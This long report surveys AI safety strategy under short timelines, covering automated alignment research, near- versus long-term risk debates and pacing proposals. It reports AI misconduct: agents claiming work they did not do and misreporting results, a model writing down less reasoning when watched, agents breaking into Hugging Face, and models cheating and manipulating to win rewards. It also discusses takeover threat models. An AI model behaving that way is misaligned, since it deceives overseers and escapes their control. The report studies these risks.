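The agents had received only a question and some context, with no hints about promising approaches. A good agenda would also tell them what evidence would settle the question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents that kind of help. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set out the conditions each had to meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper,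 its code and its data. They had no time limit but averaged only about 14 hours per problem.

Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the agents claimed work they had not done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records. Newer models may be more trustworthy, since GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of 15 problems and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6. But Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. The standard was strict, since one failed condition was enough to reject a paper, and the problems came from fields such as plasma physics and chemistry. Even so, this study resembles a handover more than the others do, and it suggests that clear instructions alone aren't enough for current agents.

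There is less evidence on whether AI can choose the research questions. For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five papers with AI-formulated questions as mostly correct but not very novel. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Ratings by AI reviewers are weak evidence of quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This matters for Chen and colleagues' results, because their agents made progress thanks to good benchmarks that people had already built.

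### Why conceptual research is different

None of these experiments tested agent foundations, the field Nesov had in mind. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research from conceptual research, which asks what developers should aim for and how they could measure it. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. Carlsmith is also more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. People often check conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a weak check. He hopes AI systems can first do a huge amount of empirical research, and that this will help people automate the rest safely.

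Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI-written safety research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI systems that share training data and methods may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5 percent.

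In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. This weakens Nesov's argument, which depends on current researchers recognising which directions are worth handing on.

### Which slow research to start now

How a likely handover to AI affects a slow project depends mainly on why the project is slow. Research that takes years because it needs a lot of engineering or trial and error loses value. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for their agents and $150 an hour for human researchers. Someone who plans to spend three years improving training methods against existing benchmarks should expect agents to overtake them. One reader of Nesov's post therefore suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects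 until engineering is cheap. That advice does not apply to safeguards that current models need.

Cotton-Barratt expects AI agents to do plenty of empirical research before AI can do good conceptual research. This makes work on what to measure more valuable, because the agents need the right targets. A benchmark for a neglected kind of failure might once have taken years to attract enough researchers, but thousands of agents could start using it immediately. Methods for checking AI-written research become more valuable for the same reason, and they would also make a handover safer.

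Theoretical research gains if it produces precise questions whose answers people or computers can check. David Africa, who reviewed one of the papers for Kirgis and colleagues, thinks AI can already help suggest ways to formalise a vague idea. But he does not expect that within 18 months it will be able to judge whether a formal version captures the original concern. He wants funders to stop paying for more experimental capacity and invest in researchers with good judgement about what to study. The failures Kirgis and colleagues observed are consistent with this advice, but two papers are little evidence on which to base a funding policy.

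Some research is slow because the data take years to collect. A reader of Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, which needs measurements of the same people over long periods. In AI safety, a study of how officials come to rely on AI advice would face the same limit. AI systems doing research in 2031 could not observe those officials in 2027, however many systems there were, so handing research over to them makes it more valuable to start collecting such data now.

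Conceptual research that nobody can yet state clearly is unlikely to be made redundant by AI systems soon, but they are also unlikely to finish it reliably. Its value therefore still depends on how much time people have. People could have more time than the date of the first human-level AI suggests. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, pointed out that superintelligence might come much later.

Theorists can improve the odds of a handover to AI systems by writing down their open questions and what would count as an answer, which takes far less time than finishing the research. For *Into the Unknown*, an AI model drafted such documents from scientists' proposals and criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits across 15 problems. Researchers could give the same documents to better agents later.

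## Whether concern about future risks distracts from present harms

Some critics think people who prepare for powerful AI have their priorities wrong, whether they expect it in 2028 or 2045, because they are working on systems that do not exist yet while existing AI is already hurting people. By "near-term" problems, these critics mean harms that AI causes today, such as discrimination, fraud and misinformation. They therefore count human extinction as a "long-term" concern, even for someone who expects it by 2030.

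### The charge and its reverse

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued against extinction talk. The existing harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They objected to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They believe companies use such warnings to steer regulators towards imaginary dangers. Bender made a similar point to the BBC this year, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

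Critics who call extinction talk a distraction make several claims that need different evidence. One is that research funding and attention are limited. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) cites the computer scientist Mark Riedl for this argument. Another claim is about motive. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, suggested that the real purpose of the extinction statement was to slow or misdirect the EU AI Act.

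A third claim is that warnings about all-powerful AI attract investment. According to Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, these warnings encourage countries to compete for the technology, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus revived this argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

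*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the rapid development that followed made people more afraid. Even if the warnings brought in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could have that effect.

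Other writers think the greater danger is that present problems will crowd out preparation for future ones. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to Nature in *Nature and the machines*, calling its advice a serious failure of judgement. They argued that an influential journal should consider what happens if it is wrong, and that Nature had not. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price added that people could care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His title refers to the risk management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

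Price and Connelly objected to Nature's recommendation, but they did not show that anyone has cut preparation because of present harms. A UK House of Lords committee came closer to such a policy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view that people exaggerate the existential threat and that policymakers must not let it distract them from more immediate issues. But the committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

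### The case for joining the two agendas

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people focused on present harms and people focused on future risks need each other's work. Those worried about superhuman AI should care about today's problems because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form around them could shape what happens later. Those worried about privacy or biased algorithms could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

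The EU AI Act is a good example of the first benefit, since lawmakers added its duties for general-purpose models to a bill about other uses of AI. The second benefit is harder to demonstrate, but a regulator writing rules for hiring software would presumably want to know whether AI agents will be doing the hiring when the rules take effect.

Present harms may also make future catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. For instance, misinformation could weaken a country's response to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research, so it gives a reason to study these links without showing how much a planner should spend on them.

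### What the labels mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels combine four separate distinctions:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem well or can only speculate about it.
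- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

All four are matters of degree, and they need not go together. The table applies them to four examples.

| Example | AI needed | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a faulty face match | Current | Now | Documented | Severe for a few people |
| Biased algorithms that make inequality permanent | Current | Over decades | Uncertain | Large |
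| OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face | Current | July 2026 | Documented | Limited |
| AI takeover | Much more advanced | Disputed | Disputed | Extreme |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting cases like the second example because such cases belong to neither camp. The third did not exist when they wrote. The break-in was a present harm from an existing system, but safety researchers study it mainly for what it suggests about losing control of stronger ones.

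Shorter timelines make the labels "near-term" and "long-term" even less useful. In 2020 most people could assume that much more advanced AI was also far away, so "long-term" covered both. If Shlegeris is right that superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, takeover is a near-term risk even though it involves the kind of advanced AI that "long-term" used to describe.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Etzioni and Bostrom's actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet.

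Better forecasts would not settle every disagreement about whether to prioritize present harms or future risks, because some of these disagreements are about values. A person who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may choose to work on algorithmic discrimination whether they expect powerful AI in 2028 or 2060.

### The survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested the claim that fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

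Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, each group on a different topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study used all three measures. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

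| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
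| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though mostly by amounts that could be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal to them in impact.

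The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, whose figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The third study included no Britons, so it leaves open whether the fall was mainly among British participants.

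Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the results, in which she called such fears "sci-fi doom". Hoes and Gilardi also registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. However, no other team seems to have published a replication.

Participants read five headlines once, in 2024. Public debate in autumn 2026 has been far more intense. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and the post got 37 million views. Months of such coverage might affect people differently than a single reading did.

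Newer surveys do not fill this gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared an audience's views on the size and priority of existential risk before and after a book talk at Harvard in March of that year. The comparison cannot show whether people became less concerned about fraud or discrimination, and an audience at a talk on AI risk is hardly typical of the public.

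Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on such messages, so their result needs an independent check. If it holds, people who want regulation against future catastrophe may win more support by talking about present harms.

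### Budgets, careers and legislative time

A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings cannot spend all ten on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

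Whether two causes compete for a resource depends on where it would otherwise have gone. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an early attempt to answer this question, Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent separately. She thought the two kinds of work did not compete for money, since donors such as Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded work on current systems that had no bearing on advanced ones. She also saw little competition for talent, because the advanced-AI field was tiny and attracted people with different motives. She agreed with critics that future risks drew media attention away from present harms, and said she would be happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.

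Her point about donors may still hold, but the field is no longer tiny. Its funders can now pay for salaries that could attract engineers who would otherwise have tested medical or hiring software. Nobody appears to have measured how many engineers the field has drawn from such work. Counting new safety researchers would not be enough, because some of them would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable.

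Legislative time is probably the scarcest of these resources. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses while those for general-purpose models went ahead. The two sets of rules had different deadlines from the start, so the order alone doesn't show that the general-purpose rules delayed the others, though a critic could cite it as a case of concern about future risks displacing attention to present harms.

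### A measure that serves both aims and one that does not

Legally required audits could reduce both present and later harm. An auditor who checks a hiring tool for discrimination needs access to the system and its records, freedom to report problems, and a regulator who can order changes. An evaluator who checks whether a model will try to escape from a test needs the same things, though the tests differ. Sætra and Danaher mention audits as an area where the two camps might cooperate, following a proposal by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas. Their paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

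Present benefits can also change the choice between fast and slow projects. In the invented example of the safeguard tests and the training programme, the tests had an expected value of 0.60 on the earlier-arrival forecast, and the programme had 0.45. Suppose the programme's trainees spend their first year auditing tools already in use and do 0.25 units of good. With a 60 percent chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, this adds 0.15 to the programme's expected value, making it equal to that of the tests.

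That calculation measures both kinds of harm on one scale, which some critics would reject. Sætra and Danaher point out that people in AI ethics often see the choice of which risks to measure as political. Bender has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. Both groups might still support audits, but probably not because they agree on the numbers.

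A right to have deepfake pornography removed quickly would help only with present harm. It would spare victims a great deal of suffering but do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A government can justify it without making any claim about future AI.

A project that reduces both present and future harm may be worse value than separate projects for each. Suppose a specialised project prevents 10 units of either present or future harm. A funder who can afford two projects could choose one of each and prevent 10 units of present harm and 10 of future harm. Two joint projects would do better on both only if each prevented more than 5 units of present harm and more than 5 of future harm.

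## What people did when forecasts shortened

A funder can spend months choosing between projects when forecasts are stable. But forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI sharply earlier in January 2025 and again in November 2026, and some people in AI safety urged their colleagues to change plans.

### The advice of early 2025

LintzA (2025) argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both said they expected AGI within three years. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for AI that could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was six to eight years away, more than five years earlier than her 2023 estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had matched OpenAI's newest kind of model at far lower cost. Donald Trump had returned to office, while many people in AI governance had based their plans on a Democratic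 administration.

LintzA advised people to heavily discount plans that needed several years of work, such as a very strict security standard that companies might not reach for five years or more. Someone who thought AGI had only a 30 percent chance of arriving within four years could still make preparing for that case a top priority, because it would come first and preparing for it often meant giving up little if AGI arrived later.

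One reader thought the discount was too large. If AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040, the reader argued, a plan that pays off in 2040 should lose only 25 percent of its value. The reader agreed that the security standard was a poor bet, but thought the reason was that governments move slowly, not that AGI was near.

This rule is the same as multiplying a plan's value by the survival probability, and the discount can be large. Metaculus's median in January 2025 was about 2030, so a five-year plan would have lost roughly half its value. With LintzA's 30 percent chance of AGI within four years, a four-year plan loses 30 percent. It must then do more than 1.4 times as much good as work with an immediate effect to be the better choice, or 2.3 times as much if immediate work counts triple when AGI arrives early. A heavier discount would require assuming that immediate work has even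 more leverage when AGI arrives early, and LintzA's post gave no figure for that leverage.

LintzA listed efforts that now seemed less promising, including work with the EU and UK, national laws modelled on California's SB 1047, and appeals to the American left. LintzA favoured public communication, contacts in the Trump administration, and jobs at leading AI companies, where staff can use models that outsiders never see.

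The same month, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* for a concrete plan that could work if AGI arrived around 2027. His own sketch began with measures companies could take soon, such as keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring their behaviour and protecting them from theft. Interpretability and better alignment methods came in a second layer.

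In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that the whole organisation would shift its active effort to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, while keeping its older advice on other problems online. That autumn, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urged the wider movement to work on subjects such as AI welfare and the concentration of power as well as traditional AI safety.

### What followed the 2025 advice

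Hobbhahn's request is still largely unmet. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027. One of Hobbhahn's quick measures has also run into a problem. Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Apollo has moved closer to the companies by becoming one of OpenAI's first embedded assessors.

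LintzA's political advice had a mixed result. The post gave Democrats a 20 percent chance of winning the Senate in 2026. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, they won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Anyone who had dropped all contact with the American left in early 2025 would now have to rebuild it. But LintzA had also warned against alienating Democrats and suggested that part of the community keep working with them, so people who followed the whole post would have kept some of those contacts.

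The advice on Europe fared similarly, since the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses but not its duties for general-purpose models.

80,000 Hours has carried out its new strategy. Its podcast hosts now devote episodes to ways of slowing AI development, and in November Wiblin begged listeners who were worried about AI to "get off the sidelines" and, if they could, find full-time work on the problem. It is harder to say how many people changed jobs because of the strategy, since AI was already the organization's top priority before 2025 and public interest in AI has grown for other reasons.

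The forecasts did not keep moving in one direction. Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95 percent of the remote work that existed in 2022. He advised readers to "speedrun everything", meaning that someone who planned to do one thing in order to do another later should consider doing the second thing now. He later added notes to the post as his median forecast changed.

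| Date | Jurkovic's median for AGI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | end of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | end of 2029 | 3 years 10 months |
| November 2026 | around the end of 2027 | 1 year 1 month |

In February he explained that his predictions for 2025 had overestimated AI's abilities a bit, and that those abilities had changed the real world less than he expected. In November he moved his forecast back to an earlier date, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A researcher who shared his forecasts and began a two-year project in February 2026 would have expected to finish 22 months before the median date. By November, the median date was earlier than the project's planned end. A three-month project would have finished before the median date under all three forecasts.

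### Planning for the next 6 to 12 months

Jurkovic argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (13 November 2026) that most people in AI safety without technical jobs were working on the wrong things. He started from a forecast that put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. On that forecast, AI would do much of AI research during 2027, which would speed up progress. If the leading company did not solve alignment during that acceleration, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. Work that could not help bring that about in time would therefore not affect the most important decision.

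He recommends three routes:

- Persuading AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for a government.
- Lobbying California for a law or an executive order that would force them to.
- Lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months.

He recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power, since a pause would require all three measurements. He also wants them to investigate incidents and look for hidden capabilities, and he wants staff inside the companies to give them access and time. He would keep some people working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

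The forecast alone isn't enough reason for most people to switch. A median of early 2028 leaves about half the probability on later dates, even without a slowdown. If both halves matter equally, a person should switch only if they can improve the outcome more in the early half than their present work would in the late half. Someone with contacts at Anthropic may well be able to, but a person who has never met a legislator has less reason to think so. Jurkovic would answer that these campaigns have so few workers that a newcomer can matter.

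thezvi thinks that AI able to take over all AI research has a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a longer wait. Campaigning for a pause can pass both tests, because a law or an agreement between companies would still be useful in 2029. Giving up a degree or closing a training programme to campaign may fail the second.

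### How quickly the three routes could work

Jurkovic's post prompted at least one person to act within days. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that he was surprised to read in the post that only 15 full-time workers were trying to influence California's AI safety laws, and began to look into joining them. He found that speed would be a problem, because bills in California usually take effect the following January. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would start in January 2028, close to Jurkovic's median for superintelligence. To take effect sooner, a bill needs either an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or a place in the budget. The alternatives to legislation are an executive order and emergency powers.

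On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to draw up recommendations on measures such as embedded auditors and kill switches, and his office received them two months later. Ben AI Safety then began a telephone campaign to turn them into law, described in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (2026). The target of 23,552 calls comes from a model of messaging campaigns and looks far more precise than such a model can be. The campaign plans to reach 50 calls by 1 December and the full target by 1 May, with 59 percent of the calls in the final month, so it would fall far short if growth slowed in the spring. Newsom also leaves office in January, so his successor would have to sign any bill.

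Congress has more power over AI companies than California does, but an AI bill would face a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more from narrower measures with support in both parties, such as protecting models from Chinese theft, and from adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass. He is looking at the two years of the new Congress, a longer window than Jurkovic's 6 to 12 months.

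A debate in June shows how accepting one quick measure can rule out another. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal draft that would have licensed outside auditors and required the largest developers to use them. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Some safety advocates wanted to accept because waiting for a Democratic Congress would lose time. If the draft had become law, it might have blocked the California route that Jurkovic now recommends. Those who preferred to wait got a more favourable Congress about seven months later, but with the same president.

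The first route, persuading companies, needs no votes, but its weakness is competition. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but could fall several months behind if a rival's AI were doing all of the rival's research. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Campaigners would therefore have to win over several companies at roughly the same time.

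### Christiano's case for acting at once

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, public talks hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Over three evenings he explained why AI systems might try to take control, why they might succeed and what people could do about it. He called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He thinks much of that risk lies towards the end of the period or beyond, but he also sees a meaningful risk in the next 6 to 12 months.

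Christiano argues that current training methods reward AI models for high scores, and that the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. It mainly lacked agents that treated humans as obstacles and sought full control. None of the proposed fixes is reliable yet, and AI that automates research could soon make the agents far more capable.

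He thinks the chance of takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the chance will be much lower, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says no quantitative model or set of past cases supports a number, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His opinion is worth taking seriously because he helped invent RLHF and was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency until this year.

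*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano on why he favors slowing down before the danger is obvious. He says that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, someone would probably steal the system or the methods for building it, because security at the leading companies is so weak. The companies' ways of assessing risk might also miss the moment when they should stop. He therefore wants to slow down now, while a delay would do less harm, and use the time to improve security and oversight so that a later stop is possible.

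Christiano's job suggests that his argument does not rule out all slow work. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Such research usually takes years, and he presumably hopes a slowdown would provide that time.

### How pacing changes the choice

So far this report has treated the arrival date of transformative AI as something to forecast. Through pacing, people can also influence that date, and a successful pacing campaign would change the value of every other project. Suppose a deliberate slowdown prevents arrival for a set period, after which the usual annual chance resumes. The table shows the chance that a six-year project would finish before transformative AI arrives. One column uses an annual chance of 6 percent, as in earlier examples. The other uses 43 percent, the constant annual chance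 that would put the median arrival date in February 2028, in line with Jurkovic's forecast.

| Length of slowdown | In time at 6% a year | In time at 43% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 3.6% |
| 2 months | 70% | 3.9% |
| 1 year | 73% | 6.2% |
| 4 years | 88% | 33% |
| 5 years | 94% | 57% |

A one-year slowdown raises the project's expected value by 6 percent in the first column and by 74 percent in the second. People with short timelines therefore have the most to gain from buying time, even if what they care about is long-run research. But a short slowdown is not enough to make them choose slow projects. The training programme in the original example had three times the benefit of the safeguard tests, and at 43 percent a year it draws level with them only after a slowdown of about four years. (This assumes equal leverage in all worlds, and a constant annual chance probably understates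 the odds of a very late arrival.)

A slowdown also has to be useful once it starts. If every alignment researcher left to campaign for a pause, nobody would be doing the research it was meant to allow when it began. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its risks, but they say their preferred form will be impossible unless the government prepares now. They recommend measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI R&D proved unlikely, such as giving officials more information about it and developing technology to check that countries keep their agreements. Those measures suit both short and long timelines, unlike most of the routes in Jurkovic's post.

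Some forecasts already allow for a slowdown. Jurkovic's medians of late 2027 for AGI and early 2028 for superintelligence assume there will be none, but in the discussion under his first post he gave mid-2029 for superintelligence, largely because he expected events such as treaties, pauses, sabotage or war. Anyone who adds a two-year pause to a forecast like the second one counts part of the delay twice.

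### How much delay would be enough

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The second part, published on 30 November, is mostly about American legislation. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those that companies use only internally. He also proposes a speed limit under which a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

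The AI Futures Project supports most of these measures but thinks they would gain far too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the group's own model to estimate the delays. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay the full automation of AI R&D by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Holding back one large training run for six weeks while other research continues would gain only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are uncertain and come from people who want a longer slowdown.

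Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume R&D as slowly as America could without losing the race.

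The two men disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If one or two more years of work, with help from AI, would be enough to align superintelligence, waiting periods and a modest lead might provide most of that time. If the work needs five years, a two-month delay would provide about 3 percent of it. Neither can prove his estimate. Past research gives Lifland some support, since RLHF and interpretability each took about five years to reach practical use, but neither had thousands of AI agents working on it.

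Lifland's position also shows why a person can expect AI in 2027 and still plan for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the course the AI Futures Project wants America to take, year by year to 2040. The plan depends on joint regulation with China. Its first steps are urgent, but it would also need people to staff inspections and do safety research in the 2030s. People who start training now could be ready for that work if the first steps succeed.

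### The price of a wrong bet

If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, people who warned of superintelligence may lose credibility. thezvi, in *AI #194*, expects critics to use such a year to dismiss all concern about AI. He thinks forecasters who gave an explosion in 2027 a real chance should then lose a little credibility. He compares them to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a better chance in 2016 than most others did and would have lost about as much credibility if Hillary Clinton had won. But the public may not distinguish between a forecaster who said 35 percent and one who said it would happen. Kokotajlo's flat statement that the intelligence explosion will come in 2027 will be hard to defend as a probability.

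There is little sign so far that wrong forecasts have damaged anyone's reputation. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) suggested that a crash in AI investment could hurt effective altruism's reputation by discrediting talk of imminent AGI, but called it too early to tell. Jurkovic's predictions for 2025 were too bullish and Kokotajlo's dates moved later during that year, yet both kept their audience, and funding for the field grew several times over. The most confident claims concern 2027, so the main test of whether reputations will suffer is still to come. A bet would at least make a wrong forecast cost money. A reader of Jurkovic's first post offered him one on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029. Jurkovic declined, partly because he doubted that money would be worth much if he won.

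The field could also lose capacity if people abandon slow work. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, thinks the field already puts too much weight on plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, complains that people in AI safety are much less excited about capacity building than Coefficient Giving is. This is weak evidence of abandonment, because the work may always have been unpopular and the author's team wants to recruit. Training programmes such as MATS have grown since 2025. If short timelines have drawn people away from capacity building, the loss is more likely to be in projects that nobody started than in existing programmes.

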